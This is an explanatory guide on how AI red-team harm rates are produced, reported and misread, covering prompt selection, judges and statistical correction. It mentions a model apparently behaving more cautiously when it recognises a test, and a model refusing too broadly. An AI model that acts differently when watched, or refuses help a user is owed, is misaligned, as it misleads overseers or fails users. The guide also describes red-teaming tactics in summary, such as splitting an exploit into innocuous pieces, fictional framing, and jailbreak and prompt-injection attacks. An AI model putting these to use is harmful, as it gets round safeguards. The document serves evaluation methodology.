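# How to report and judge AI harm rates from unpublished red-team tests

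## What a reported harm rate is and what it depends on

Red teaming means deliberately trying to make an AI system behave badly, to find or measure its failures. A tester might ask a chatbot how to build a weapon, recast the question as fiction when the chatbot refuses, and keep the transcript. A harm rate is the share of test cases in which a person or a program scored the system's output as harmful. Researchers who use prompts meant to elicit harmful output usually call it an attack success rate. Developers quote harm rates when they release a model, vendors quote them to customers, and litigants quote them in court. The prompts, the scoring method and the number of runs often stay private.

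A hypothetical company announces that its model "gave harmful answers in 2% of red-team tests". It ran 1,000 prompts, collected one response to each and flagged 20 responses as harmful, but it published only the percentage. One flagged response out of 50 would also give 2%, and so might 1,000 mild prompts scored under a strict rule or 1,000 aggressive prompts scored under a lenient one. To interpret the figure, a reader needs to know how many responses the company collected, what prompts it used and how it decided which responses were harmful.

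### Searching for failures and measuring how often they occur

The term "red-teaming" comes from military war games, in which a red team played the enemy. It reached AI through cybersecurity, where red-teamers try to break into a particular system or network. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, gives this history in its account of a workshop it held in December 2024. It adds that red-teaming is less clearly defined for AI, and that participants acknowledged that no best practices existed yet. *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical problem* (2024) gives a usable broad definition, which is methodically probing a system as an adversary would.

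Some of this probing is a search for a single example of failure. One transcript in which a model writes working malware is enough to show that it can. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2025) describes this use of red teaming as a kind of "existence proof". Microsoft's red team takes a similar view in *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025), where one of the lessons is that "AI red teaming is not safety benchmarking". A benchmark can only measure kinds of harm that somebody has already defined, whereas the red team also looks for kinds that nobody has defined, such as the misuse of a new model's powers of persuasion. If a search finds nothing, the system may be robust or the testers may have been unlucky. CSET warns that red teaming can prove that a weakness exists but cannot guarantee that none does.

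Other red teaming is meant to measure how often failures occur, and the design of the test determines what the resulting rate means. A rate calculated from a search for failures can be misleading. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its model Claude Fable 5.1, the document describing the model's testing and risks, includes an example of such a search. Trajectory Labs, an outside contractor, spent about 74 hours sending the model over 6,500 requests to try to reproduce exploits for known software vulnerabilities, and reported 11 candidate breaks. Dividing 11 by 6,500 to get a harm rate of 0.17% would be almost meaningless, because a red-teamer may need dozens of requests for one attempt and chooses each one based on earlier answers.

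The 11 also depends on what counts as a break. Anthropic reviewed the transcripts and judged that in one case its policy permitted what the model had done. In the other ten, the testers had split the task into innocuous pieces that the policy also permits. Four of those ten ended in a working exploit, each time with the help of a second, less capable model. The count is therefore 11 if every reported case is a break, four if only working exploits are, and zero if only policy violations are. The exercise was still informative as a search, since it found a specific way for a patient attacker to assemble an exploit from harmless-looking parts.

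CSET goes further, arguing that red teaming of language models, as currently practised, cannot produce quantifiable results about risk. That seems right for open-ended searches but too strong for a test with a fixed list of prompts and a fixed scoring rule. Such a test does yield a quantity, though perhaps a narrower one than the headline suggests. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (2024) proposes that organisers decide beforehand whether an exercise is meant to illustrate a handful of vulnerabilities or identify a broad range of them. But even a broad list of vulnerabilities does not give a rate, which also needs a denominator that someone chose for a reason.

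### The components of a harm rate

A reported harm rate depends on seven choices: the system configuration, the base prompts, the attacks allowed, the number of attempts per prompt, the harm criterion, the judge and the aggregation method. A tester can get a different rate from the same model by changing any one of them.

The system configuration covers the model version, the system prompt (standing instructions that the operator places before the user's message), the sampling settings, the tools and the safety filters in force during the test. Anthropic ran its single-turn test of harmful requests on Fable 5.1 in two configurations. Through the API with no system prompt, 94.67% of responses were harmless. On the claude.ai website, with a near-final version of the production system prompt, 99.53% were harmless. The harm rates were therefore 5.33% and 0.47%, about an elevenfold difference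 for the same model weights. The ranking of models also depended on the configuration, as Fable 5.1 did worse than the earlier Claude Opus 5 without a system prompt but better on claude.ai. Neither test included the further safeguards that Anthropic applies in production, so neither figure is the harm rate a customer would encounter.

The base prompts are the harmful requests before any rewording or attack. Changing the mix of base prompts can change the harm rate even if nothing else changes. Gray Swan, another outside tester of Fable 5.1, ran an automated attacker on 100 harmful queries and 100 "dual-use" queries, which have both legitimate and harmful uses. The attacker extracted useful information for two of the dual-use queries and none of the harmful ones. A press office could accurately report this as 0% of harmful queries, 2% of dual-use queries or 1% overall.

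A reported harm rate can depend heavily on which attacks the test permits. In *What Counts as Attack Success?*, Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026) tested two small open models on the same 520 base prompts under two attacks. One attack appends an optimised string of characters to the prompt. The other suppresses the internal signal that leads the model to refuse. All eight judges they tried gave the second attack the higher success rate, by at least 58 percentage points. But the second attack requires the ability to alter the model's internals, which an ordinary user of a chat service does not have, so a harm rate that includes it does not measure what such a user could achieve.

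If one success is enough for a prompt to count, more attempts raise the reported harm rate. Chouldechova and colleagues calculate that a prompt that works one time in a hundred has a 98% chance of working at least once in 392 tries.

A harm rate also depends on the harm criterion, the written rule for what counts as harmful, and on the judge, the person, classifier or language model that applies it. Anthropic calls its grading "deliberately conservative". In one of its cases, the model declined to name a dose for an injection but then explained how to inject more safely. Graders count such procedural detail against the model, even when the response discourages drug use. Another laboratory could defensibly score the same reply as harmless. Judges also differ. On the same 520 responses, Wan and colleagues obtained a harm rate of 1.9% from one automated judge and 7.7% from another.

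Aggregation is the rule, often overlooked by readers, that turns many individual verdicts into one figure. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) contains two such rules. For prompt injection (malicious instructions hidden in material that the model reads), OpenAI averages the model's successes over all queries. For jailbreaks spread over several turns of conversation, it reports a worst case, in which the model passes only if it withstands every one of a given number of attacks. An average can hide a failure concentrated in one subject. Suppose that in the invented report all 20 flagged responses came from the 50 prompts about self-harm. The company could still report a harm rate of 2%, even though the rate was 40% on self-harm and zero on everything else.

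### When two harm rates can be compared

Most people who quote a harm rate want to compare it with another one, be it a competitor's or last year's. Chouldechova and colleagues ask when such a comparison means anything, and they answer with a distinction from statistics. The quantity one wants to know (the estimand) is a probability: the chance that a system gives a truly harmful response to a request drawn from some stated population of requests, under stated rules about what the attacker may do. The figure that the test returns (the estimate) is evidence about that probability. For a test with one response per prompt the two look like this:

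- wanted: α = Pr[ s(R, P) = 1 ], where P is a prompt drawn from the population, R is the system's response, and s is an ideal ruling that equals 1 when the response is truly harmful;
- obtained: (1/n) × Σ J(Rᵢ, Pᵢ), where the n prompts are the ones the tester actually used and J is the verdict of the actual judge.

In the invented report, the second line equals 20/1,000. The test uses a particular list of prompts instead of the population and a fallible judge instead of the ideal ruling. Either substitution can introduce error even if the other does not.

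A comparison is meaningful if two conditions hold. The first, called conceptual coherence, is that the two quantities the tests estimate must themselves be worth comparing. Suppose that in a clinical trial, 65% of patients survive on a new treatment and 40% on the standard one. If both figures are for survival at three years, they are at least the same kind of figure. If the researchers had counted survival at two years for the new treatment and three years for the standard one, nobody would accept the result, because patients on the new treatment had a year less in which to die. Enrolling more patients might make the difference statistically significant, but the two figures would still measure different things.

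No competent medical team would do this, but the paper finds the equivalent in well-cited work on jailbreaking. The same problem would arise with the invented report if a second invented company published a harm rate of 6% after collecting ten responses to each prompt and counting a prompt as failed if any of the ten was harmful. Its model would look three times worse than the first company's. Yet the share of its individual responses that were harmful could be anywhere from 0.6%, if each failed prompt drew one harmful response, to 6%, if all ten were harmful. The first company's 2% is within that range, so even with the same prompts and the same judge, the two published rates don't show which model produces harmful responses more often.

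The second condition is measurement validity, which means that each estimate must measure the quantity it stands for. This condition fails when the prompts misrepresent the population or when the judge makes errors. Using the same judge for both systems does not solve the problem if that judge misclassifies one system's style of refusal more often than the other's.

This seems right as a standard for publishing comparisons, though a reader can sometimes manage with less. If the second company had reported 1% under its harsher rule, using the same prompts and an equally reliable judge, its one-attempt rate could be at most 1%. A reader could then prefer its model to the first company's with some confidence, subject to sampling error, because the reader would know which way the difference in rules shifts the comparison. When the methods are unpublished, the reader usually doesn't know this.

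A company's own figures can fail the first condition from one year to the next. OpenAI cautions that its policies, graders and datasets change over time, and that readers should generally not compare scores from its earlier system cards directly with new ones. A fall from 4% to 2% between two system cards might reflect an improvement in the model or a change in the test.

### Three claims that one number can carry

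"Harmful in 2% of red-team tests" can stand for three different claims, which Chouldechova and colleagues call descriptive, inferential and evaluative.

The descriptive claim is that 20 of the 1,000 responses in this test were harmful. To support it, the company would have to report both counts, the system configuration, the prompts and attacks, and the harm criterion, and show how reliable its judge was. Without evidence of the judge's reliability, the company can claim only that the judge flagged 20 responses.

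The inferential claim is that the model would respond harmfully to about 2% of similar prompts. To support it, the company has to name the population of prompts that its test prompts represent and explain how it selected them. It also has to state the uncertainty, including how much the figure varies when the test is repeated. If its staff wrote down 1,000 requests that struck them as dangerous, there may be no population to name. NIST, the US standards institute, makes the same distinction for AI benchmarks in general in its *New Report* of February 2026, separating accuracy on a fixed set of questions from accuracy across the wider universe of similar questions. The second has wider margins of error because the choice of questions adds random variation. In NIST's data, some pairs of models may differ significantly on the fixed set but not on the wider universe.

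Calling a system safe, or safer than another, is a judgment that requires facts no red-team test contains. One is how often people make requests like those in the test. At a rate of 2%, a hundred requests a month would produce two harmful responses, and a million would produce 20,000. OpenAI built its main test set around cases that its existing models handled badly, and it states that the error rates do not represent average traffic. The judgment also depends on how bad the flagged responses were, how persistent real attackers are, what other safeguards are in place, and whether the model behaves the same way in use as it does under test. The International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) notes that models now more commonly distinguish test settings from real deployment.

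Precise measurement also doesn't make up for a poor definition of harm. Chouldechova and colleagues imagine a tester who defines an undesirable response as one that contains the word "hibiscus". The tester could measure that rate almost perfectly and still learn nothing about safety.

### Where unpublished figures appear

System cards are the most informative of the places where companies usually report harm rates. Anthropic says the prompts behind its 94.67% figure cover 16 policy areas and seven languages, and it gives a margin of error, but it does not publish the prompts. Readers can therefore reconstruct part of the descriptive claim and have to take the rest on trust. Companies have reasons to withhold details, including proprietary data and the security risk of revealing how they look for vulnerabilities, both of which CSET mentions.

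Press statements tend to go straight to a judgment about the model. When OpenAI launched Astra, it called the model "significantly safer in higher-risk scenarios" than its predecessor. That comparison rests on OpenAI's own tests, and the sentence gives no number. Findings from vendors and contractors often reach the public through the client. For example, 10a Labs ran over 6,700 prompts against Fable 5.1, and Anthropic reported the firm's conclusion that refusals were "consistently restrictive in cyber tasks".

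Regulators may receive more information than the public does. *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical problem* recounts that an October 2023 executive order by President Biden sought to make developers of high-risk models share the results of all their red-team safety tests. The government has since rescinded the order. Anthropic now maintains a compliance framework for California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the European Union's code of practice on general-purpose AI. Litigation can also reveal internal figures, as it has with Meta's. Staff compile such figures for colleagues who already know how the tests were set up, so the document that reaches a court may explain very little of this.

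## Where the test prompts come from

Someone has to choose the test prompts before a company can report that 2% of a model's responses were harmful. Prompt provenance is the record of who wrote or collected those prompts, when, how they selected them, and whether the developer had used them before.

### Which abuses the prompts represent

A threat model describes who might misuse a system, why and how. *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (2025), a set of best practices for safety testing, begins with threat modelling and connects it to test design. If a company skips this step, its prompts will probably reflect whatever its staff happened to think of.

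Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduces a safety index with an unusually explicit scope. The firm, which benchmarks AI models, limited the first version to harms that nearly everyone condemns and that have no legitimate use, such as help with cyberattacks or with chemical and biological weapons. It left out bias and manipulation because the correct response is a matter of judgment, and data privacy because it depends heavily on context. Readers can see from these exclusions that a model could do well on the index and still manipulate its users. The firm says industry partners identified the harms of most concern. Several of its partners develop models, which is a reason to record who chose the harms as well as which harms they chose.

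The record should also include the number of prompts for each kind of abuse and some evidence of how hard they are. Chouldechova and colleagues point out that testers have no principled way to make prompts equally difficult across subjects. A model may get easy prompts on adult content and hard ones on hate speech. If it then fails more often on hate speech, the difference in difficulty may be the reason.

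### Prompts that are not harmful

A test has content validity if its items reflect what the tester wants to measure. For a harm rate, this means that complying with a prompt must itself be harmful. Chouldechova and colleagues checked this for 160 "harmful" prompts that Chu and colleagues had published in a comparison of jailbreaks, which are attacks meant to get around a model's refusals. The set contains ten prompts for each of 16 categories taken from the usage policies of large AI providers.

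Chu and colleagues had also sent the prompts without any attack and collected one response to each. They scored 31% of the responses from Llama 2 7B Chat as successes, and 52% of those from Vicuna 7B. In some categories, including adult content, the share reached 80% to 94%. Reading the prompts suggests that the rates were high because many of the prompts were not harmful, rather than because the models were remarkably unsafe. One prompt asks for tips on using adult dating apps, and another asks how paid subscriptions to adult websites work. On any reasonable reading, the providers' policies do not forbid answering either.

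Chouldechova and colleagues then judged the ten prompts on political activities against the OpenAI policy that was probably in force at the time of the original study. They found one clear violation, seven borderline cases and two harmless requests. The problem is usually that a prompt asks whether the model *can* do something forbidden instead of asking it to do it. For example, one asks whether the model can generate campaign materials for various demographic groups. Llama 3 replied that it could and asked for details, apparently assuming that the user meant a marketing campaign. A model that complied with all ten prompts would have a harm rate of 10% if only the clear violation counts, and 80% if the borderline cases count too. Chu and colleagues had reported attack success above 80% in this category on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and concluded that jailbreaks defeat OpenAI's ban on political uses.

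The re-reading is one team's judgment, and several of its verdicts depend on how broadly one reads the word "facilitate" in OpenAI's policy. It gives verdicts on individual prompts for only one of the 16 categories, so it doesn't establish what share of the whole set is invalid. But it shows that a published harm rate can come largely from prompts that a careful reader would reject, and outsiders could discover this only because the prompts were public. A company that keeps its prompts private can do the same check internally. For each prompt, it would record which rule the model would break by complying and which version of the policy contains that rule, since OpenAI has changed its policy several times since the study. People who did not write the prompts could then report how many they accept as harmful.

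### Who wrote them

Experts, members of the public, language models and real users can all supply prompts, and each source has its own bias. Anthropic asks for clinical and subject-matter experts, particularly for cases on the border between pass and fail, in *What we look for in a wellbeing evaluation*, its guidance for researchers seeking grants. Specialists know which details would make a response dangerous, but they may phrase requests in ways that few users would.

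Public competitions produce more varied prompts. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) helped analyse one in which over 400 people tried to hijack AI agents through prompt injection. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* reports more than 250,000 attempts on 13 models, with at least one success against every model. Competitors adapt to their targets and repeat what works, so their prompts represent determined attackers much better than they represent ordinary users.

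Language models can write prompts in bulk. *AfriGuard* (2026), a safety benchmark for African languages, used them to generate its unsafe prompts so that human data collectors would be less exposed to such material. However, machine-written requests may resemble one another, or resemble the examples from which the tested model learned to refuse, in which case the harm rate will be too low. Testers who use this method should record which model wrote the prompts, what instructions it had, and how many of them a person checked.

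### Filtering and selection

Few testers use every prompt they collect. They usually start by removing duplicates, and a report should give the number of distinct base prompts that remain. The 1,000 prompts in the invented report could be 50 harmful requests, each reworded 20 times. All 20 harmful responses might then come from a single request, and the company would have found only one weakness. Repetition also makes the rate less certain than it would be with 1,000 distinct requests, which the section on sample size covers. As a rough guide, Anthropic suggests at least 1,000 distinct items for a simple single-turn test and at least 100 for a complex conversational one.

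Testers may also remove prompts that every model handles well. This is reasonable because such prompts can't distinguish one model from another, but it raises the harm rate. If the invented company dropped 800 prompts that had never caused a failure, the same 20 harmful responses would give a rate of 10%.

The most misleading way to select prompts is to keep the ones that once caused a failure. Suppose a company writes 5,000 candidate prompts, and its old model gives a harmful response to each of them 20% of the time. The company runs every prompt once and keeps the 1,000 or so that produced a harmful response. The old model's recorded harm rate on this set is 100%, because the company dropped every prompt that got a harmless response. If the company runs the same model on the set again, about 200 prompts will produce harmful responses, a rate of 20%. A new model that was no safer would also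 score about 20%, and the company could announce that it had cut harmful responses by four-fifths.

Some developers build test sets from past failures, as OpenAI did for GPT-6 Astra. This is a sensible way to check whether known problems persist, but any comparison with an older model needs fresh responses from that model.

Even fresh responses don't remove all of the bias. Suppose two models are equally safe overall, but the old one fails 40% of the time on half of the candidate prompts and never on the other half, while the new one does the reverse. A set built from the old model's failures contains only prompts from the half on which it is weak, so the old model will fail 40% of the time on that set and the new one will never fail. In practice models share many weaknesses, so the effect should be smaller. CAISI reports that when the competition's analysts re-ran successful attacks on other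 models, attacks that had worked on the more robust models were particularly likely to work on the less robust ones, while the reverse did not hold. A report should therefore name the model whose failures supplied the prompts, as well as the selection rule.

### Plain and adversarial requests

Test prompts can be plain requests for something harmful or adversarial ones, which disguise the request with, for example, a fictional frame or a false claim of authority. Models usually fail more often on adversarial prompts, so the mix can determine the overall harm rate.

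Suppose that 900 prompts in the invented report are plain and 100 are adversarial, and that the model gives harmful responses to 0.5% of the plain prompts and 15.5% of the adversarial ones. The expected number of harmful responses is 4.5 + 15.5 = 20, which is the published 2%. With 500 prompts of each kind, it would be 2.5 + 77.5 = 80, or 8%. The model is the same in both cases. If *a* is the adversarial share of the prompts, then

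harm rate = 0.5% + *a* × 15 percentage points,

so the company could obtain any figure between 0.5% and 15.5% by choosing *a*. Publishing the two rates separately, with the number of prompts behind each, lets readers calculate the figure for whatever mix they expect to face. A list of the kinds of prompt is less useful without their proportions. Anthropic, for instance, describes testing clear violations of its policy, ambiguous contexts and long conversations, which tells a reader what is in the mix but not how to undo it.

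Some test sets also include harmless requests, which should be left out of the harm rate's denominator. Artificial Analysis tests harmful and harmless requests about the same kinds of harm, because otherwise a model that refused everything would get the best score. It measures refusals on the harmful requests and compliance on the harmless ones, then combines the two. If half of the invented company's 1,000 prompts had been harmless, 20 harmful responses to the other 500 would mean a harm rate of 4%, not 2%.

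### Languages

Many companies serve users in dozens of languages but may write most of their test prompts in one. Earlier research found that translating a harmful request into a language with little training data could get it past a model's safeguards. But Petersen, in *How Attackers Persuade AI Agents to Break the Rules*, reports that researchers at EPFL, a Swiss technical university, found similar rates of harmful task completion by AI agents in all seven languages they tested. English results may or may not carry over to other languages, so a tester needs to report prompts and failures for each language.

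Translation alone may not produce an equivalent test, because slang, coded terms and crisis services differ from place to place. Chouldechova and colleagues give the example of measuring toxic speech in Canada, where a tester would need one definition of toxicity but different procedures for English and French.

Scoring can also fail. When *AfriGuard* tried using language models as judges, up to 70% of the judgments on unsafe native-language prompts failed or were blocked. If 10 of 100 responses are harmful and the judge returns verdicts on only 30, chosen at random, it would flag about three. A tester who treats the missing verdicts as harmless would then report a rate of 3% instead of 10%. The record should therefore include the number of missing verdicts in each language.

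### Single prompts and conversations

In the invented report, each test consists of a single prompt and a single response. Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (13 November 2026) argues against relying on tests like this. It is a set of recommendations based on the company's experience of building tests, though some news reports called it a research paper. As informed professional advice, it should carry less weight than an experiment.

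Anthropic argues that people often extract harmful information gradually. Ryan, in *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading*, quotes the company's warning that "a model that handles the first message well may respond inappropriately by the fifth". The Indian newspaper Business Standard describes an example in which a user slowly presents a romance scam as an attempt to find a financially secure partner for a widowed relative. Each question may look innocent, and only the whole conversation shows that the user wants to target vulnerable people. Anthropic recommends having a second AI model play the user and respond to what the tested model writes, so the conversation can develop differently on each run. The tested model fails if any of its responses is inappropriate.

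The company also argues that a refusal rate is a poor measure of safety. A model that refuses every question about suicide would do well on a test that counts refusals. Yet Ryan quotes Anthropic as saying that "when a user is in crisis, simply declining to engage is, itself, a failure". A prompt set should therefore include requests that deserve a helpful answer. Anthropic has a commercial interest in this view, since customers dislike models that refuse too much, but *Who Judges the Judges?* (2026) offers some outside support. On this Chinese-language benchmark, the refusal rates of four models did not by themselves explain which models gave fewer unsafe responses.

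Single-prompt tests are still useful. They are cheap and easy to repeat, and they measure how a model handles an opening request. Anthropic uses them alongside other kinds of evaluation. One of its tests uses synthetic messages about suicide and self-harm, with no earlier conversation or system prompt.

Evidence on how much a conversation changes the harm rate is mixed. According to Petersen, the EPFL team found that some models completed harmful tasks about twice as often over several turns as in single-prompt tests. *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models* (2026) compares refusal rates for eight models on AgentHarm, a set of harmful tasks for AI agents. The single-turn and multi-turn rates differed by 6.3 percentage points on average, with the multi-turn rate higher for four models and lower for four. The two tests also differed in prompt format and tools, so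 the researchers don't treat this as a controlled comparison. A likely explanation for the conflict is that the EPFL attacker adapted to the model's answers, whereas extra turns in an agent test may only be further steps in the same task. If so, the attacker's persuasion affects the harm rate more than the number of turns does.

So "multi-turn" can describe quite different tests. *TurnFlow* (2026) notes that most earlier work used fixed prompts, static transcripts or user paths set in advance, which leaves out users who react. A report should say whether the user's side was scripted or simulated, which model played the user and with what instructions, and how long the conversations lasted. A useful example for conversation length is *CompanionSafe* (2026), a test of AI companions whose researchers generate all 1,300 dialogues separately at one, three, five and seven turns and calculate a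 harm rate for each length.

A rate per conversation also can't be compared with the invented company's rate per response. If each response had an independent 2% chance of being harmful, 9.6% of five-response conversations would contain at least one harmful response. However, failures within a real conversation are unlikely to be independent.

### Prompts the model has already met

A developer can lower a harm rate by training the model on the test prompts, sometimes without knowing it. Chouldechova and colleagues describe a team that runs a benchmark on two successive versions of a system, months apart. Between the two runs, the developers include the benchmark in the new version's training data. The procedure is identical both times, but the second score may only show that the model learned the answers to those particular questions.

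Public prompts are especially exposed to this. Anthropic's *Red teaming and model evaluations* says that one of the company's red-team datasets had been downloaded hundreds of thousands of times by developers trying to make their own models safer. That is a good use of the data, but it makes the prompts a poor test of those models. This is one reason to keep test prompts private, in addition to the security reasons discussed in a later section.

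A team can get a similar effect without any training. It runs the test, adjusts the system prompt or a filter, runs the test again and keeps whatever lowers the harm rate. After enough rounds, the system may do better on the test prompts than on other prompts that pose the same risk. Martin (2026), in *Automating eval design and hillclimbing with Claude*, guides developers through this kind of step-by-step improvement and warns that it is hard to do "without fooling yourself". The standard precaution is to set aside prompts that nobody consults during development. Suppose the invented company had used 500 of its prompts this way during development and kept 500 back. If all 20 harmful responses came from the unused half, the estimate for new prompts should be 4%.

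A test can instead overstate the harm rate if researchers tune an attack on the same base prompts they later use to measure its success. Some researchers do this, while others tune on one set and measure on another. Using the same set tends to give a higher attack success rate, because the attack may exploit quirks of those particular prompts. A report should therefore record whether the model's developers, the attackers or both had seen the prompts beforehand.

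Fresh prompts solve the contamination problem but make it harder to compare one year's result with the next. Running the old model on the new prompts makes the results comparable again, if the old model is still available.

### From red-team rates to ordinary use

To convert a red-team rate into a rate for ordinary use, a company also needs to know how often people make such requests, which it can measure from real traffic. Chouldechova and colleagues note that if testers drew their prompts from the harmful requests users actually send, differences between subjects would reflect how the system behaves in deployment.

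Suppose the invented company found in its logs that one request in 200 resembled its plain test prompts and one in 10,000 resembled its adversarial ones. A million requests would include 5,000 like the plain prompts, producing 25 harmful responses at a harm rate of 0.5%, and 100 like the adversarial prompts, producing 15.5 at a rate of 15.5%. The total is about 40 harmful responses per million requests, or 0.004%, which is one five-hundredth of the published 2% for the same model.

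Even this figure assumes that models fail as often on the test prompts as on the real requests they resemble. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) quotes Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies AI risk, on the difficulty of ensuring that results apply much beyond the settings tested. Anthropic also warns, in describing an update to its testing tool Petri, that models may behave more cautiously when they recognise a test. Artificial-looking prompts may therefore produce a harm rate that is too low.

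The calculation also leaves out harmful answers to innocent questions. For example, a person who asks about the right dose of a drug may get a dangerous answer. A random sample of traffic would include such exchanges, but a set of malicious prompts would not.

Besides raising privacy concerns, sampling user traffic can miss rare abuses. If one request in a million seeks help with a weapon, a random sample of 10,000 requests has about a 1% chance of containing at least one. Testers therefore still have to write the prompts for rare and severe abuses. Logs also reflect the people who use the product now and the attacks they have tried so far. Any rate based on logs needs a date, a description of the product and its users, and a count of the conversations the company removed before sampling.

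## Deciding which responses count as harmful and checking the judge

After collecting the responses, a tester has to define what counts as harmful, choose a judge to apply that definition, and check how often the judge is wrong.

### Refusal, compliance and consequence

A response can be judged harmful because the model failed to refuse, because it did what the user asked, or because its answer could cause harm. These three criteria give the same result for most responses, but not all. In an example from Wan and colleagues, a model agreed to explain how to make a bomb but then gave a recipe for a sauce, so it neither refused nor complied. Another model, asked for fake news, wrote an absurd story about pirates who demand a victim's underwear. It arguably complied, but nobody would believe the story.

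Refusal is the easiest of these to check, because a program can search for stock phrases. Wan and colleagues took a list of 37 phrases from earlier work, which includes "I cannot" but also "never" and "is not". A harmful answer that contains the word "never" counts as a refusal, and a harmless joke that contains none of the phrases counts as a successful attack. Compliance takes more judgment. The HarmBench classifier, a model trained to score attacks, checks whether the response is an unambiguous instance of the behaviour the user requested. Consequence requires the most knowledge. A labeller who can program can tell whether code would work, but may accept an invented claim about the history of an unfamiliar country.

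The right criterion depends on the purpose of the test. Wan and colleagues vary theirs with the severity of the request. For weapons or hacking, a response counts as harmful if it offers steps towards the goal, even steps that would fail. For fake news or insults, a response counts only if it could plausibly cause harm, so obvious jokes don't count. These criteria seem reasonable, but different ones could greatly change the harm rate. Suppose the invented company counted only responses that could cause harm, and another 30 responses complied with the request but gave useless instructions. Its harm rate would be 2% under its own criterion and 5% if it counted every response that complied.

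Researchers often don't state what they count as harmful. Wan and colleagues reviewed 76 red-teaming papers from major conferences and databases, 66 of which report an attack success rate. Only five papers develop their own definition of harm, 23 adopt one from earlier work, 18 leave the definition to the judging model, and 23 give none (some papers do more than one of these). When the definition is left to the model, the criterion may be only a line in a prompt that asks for a harmfulness rating from 1 to 5. The review did not cover company reports, so its counts describe only academic practice.

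### Eight judges on the same responses

To test how much the judge matters, Wan and colleagues had different judges score the same 1,040 responses, which their two models, Llama 2 and Llama 3, gave under the optimised-string attack. One of the researchers labelled every response by hand and counted 48 as harmful. Eight automated judges then scored them: the phrase list, three classifiers, and GPT-4o with four different prompts.

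The table shows each judge's harm rate for the two models, its errors measured against the human labels, and its Cohen's kappa. Kappa measures agreement between two judges. It is 1 when they always agree and 0 when they agree only as often as they would by chance.

| Judge | Llama 2 | Llama 3 | Harmful responses missed (of 48) | Harmless responses flagged (of 992) | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
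| Human labels | 4.2% | 5.0% | – | – | – |
| Phrase list | 6.7% | 6.3% | 7 | 27 | 0.69 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 6.7% | 5.8% | 3 | 20 | 0.79 |
| HarmBench classifier | 4.4% | 1.9% | 21 | 6 | 0.65 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 3.5% | 7.7% | 35 | 45 | 0.21 |
| GPT-4o, scale, no criteria | 4.6% | 4.6% | 16 | 16 | 0.65 |
| GPT-4o, yes/no, no criteria | 4.4% | 5.2% | 10 | 12 | 0.76 |
| GPT-4o, scale, with criteria | 6.3% | 6.2% | 7 | 24 | 0.71 |
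| GPT-4o, yes/no, with criteria | 4.4% | 4.6% | 9 | 8 | 0.81 |

The lowest and highest harm rates (1.9% and 7.7%) are both for Llama 3, and kappa ranges from 0.21 to 0.81. All eight judges agreed on most responses, leaving 918 unflagged and flagging 10. They disagreed on the other 112, but those included 39 of the 48 harmful responses, which determine the harm rate.

When harm is rare, a judge's overall accuracy is a poor measure of how well it detects harmful responses. OpenAI Moderation agreed with the human labels on 92% of responses but missed 35 of the 48 harmful ones. A judge that never flagged anything would have agreed on 95%. A judge's harm rate can also be right by accident. GPT-4o, given a rating scale but no stated criteria, missed 16 harmful responses and flagged 16 harmless ones, so its overall rate matched the human rate exactly even though a third of the responses it flagged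 were harmless.

If a judge gives scores, evaluators also have to choose the score at which a response counts as harmful. Counting every response that this judge rated 3 or more out of 5 gives a harm rate of 4.6%. Some published work counts only the maximum score, which would give 1.3% on the same ratings. The cutoff matters less when few scores fall in the middle of the scale. Another of the GPT-4o prompts used a scale from 0 to 10, and its scores clustered at the two ends, so changing the cutoff moved the rate only between 5.6% and 6.2%.

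Two of the judges disagreed about which model was safer. The human labels showed little difference between the models, and six of the eight judges put them within a percentage point of each other. But Llama 2 looked more vulnerable under the HarmBench classifier, and Llama 3 looked more vulnerable under OpenAI Moderation. Only the second difference remained statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The HarmBench classifier missed 16 of Llama 3's 26 harmful responses, and 14 of those 16 answered requests for misinformation, such as fake reviews. OpenAI Moderation wrongly flagged 34 Llama 3 responses, 32 of which the phrase list identified as refusals. It had scored each response without the request, and a refusal that mentions bombs can look dangerous out of context. A company could have picked either judge in good faith, so there is good reason to follow the paper's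 advice and report a comparison under more than one.

One person assigned all the human labels, using a criterion they wrote after a pilot round and without seeing the judges' verdicts. Somebody else might have labelled some of the 112 disputed responses differently, so the error counts measure how much each judge disagreed with one careful reader. The spread between the judges doesn't depend on those labels. The experiment is small, with English prompts from one dataset and two models that are now old, so the spread may be larger or smaller in other tests.

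### How judge errors change the rate

A judge's sensitivity is the share of truly harmful responses that it flags, and its specificity is the share of harmless responses that it leaves unflagged. Flagged responses come from two sources. The judge catches some of the harmful responses, and it flags some of the harmless ones by mistake. Adding the two gives

observed rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate).

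When the true rate is low, nearly all responses are harmless, so even a small share of mistakes among them can outnumber the real cases. If the tester knows the sensitivity and specificity, rearranging the equation recovers the true rate:

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

Epidemiologists call this the Rogan-Gladen correction, after a 1978 paper on estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) recommends it for tests scored by a language model.

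Applied to the invented company's 2%, the correction gives very different answers for judges that all sound accurate:

| Sensitivity | Specificity | True harm rate | Genuine cases among the 20 flagged | Harmful responses missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.99 | 1.3% | about 10 | 2 or 3 |
| 0.80 | 0.98 | 0% | none | none |
| 0.50 | 0.999 | 3.8% | about 19 | about 19 |

These values are realistic. In Wan and colleagues' data, the best GPT-4o prompt had a sensitivity of 0.81 and a specificity of 0.992. Llama Guard 3 had a specificity of 0.98, so a tester using it would expect to measure a harm rate of 2% even for a model that never did anything harmful. If the measured rate is 2% and the specificity is below 0.98, the formula gives a negative rate, which means that chance has affected the figures or that the specificity was measured on responses unlike those in the test.

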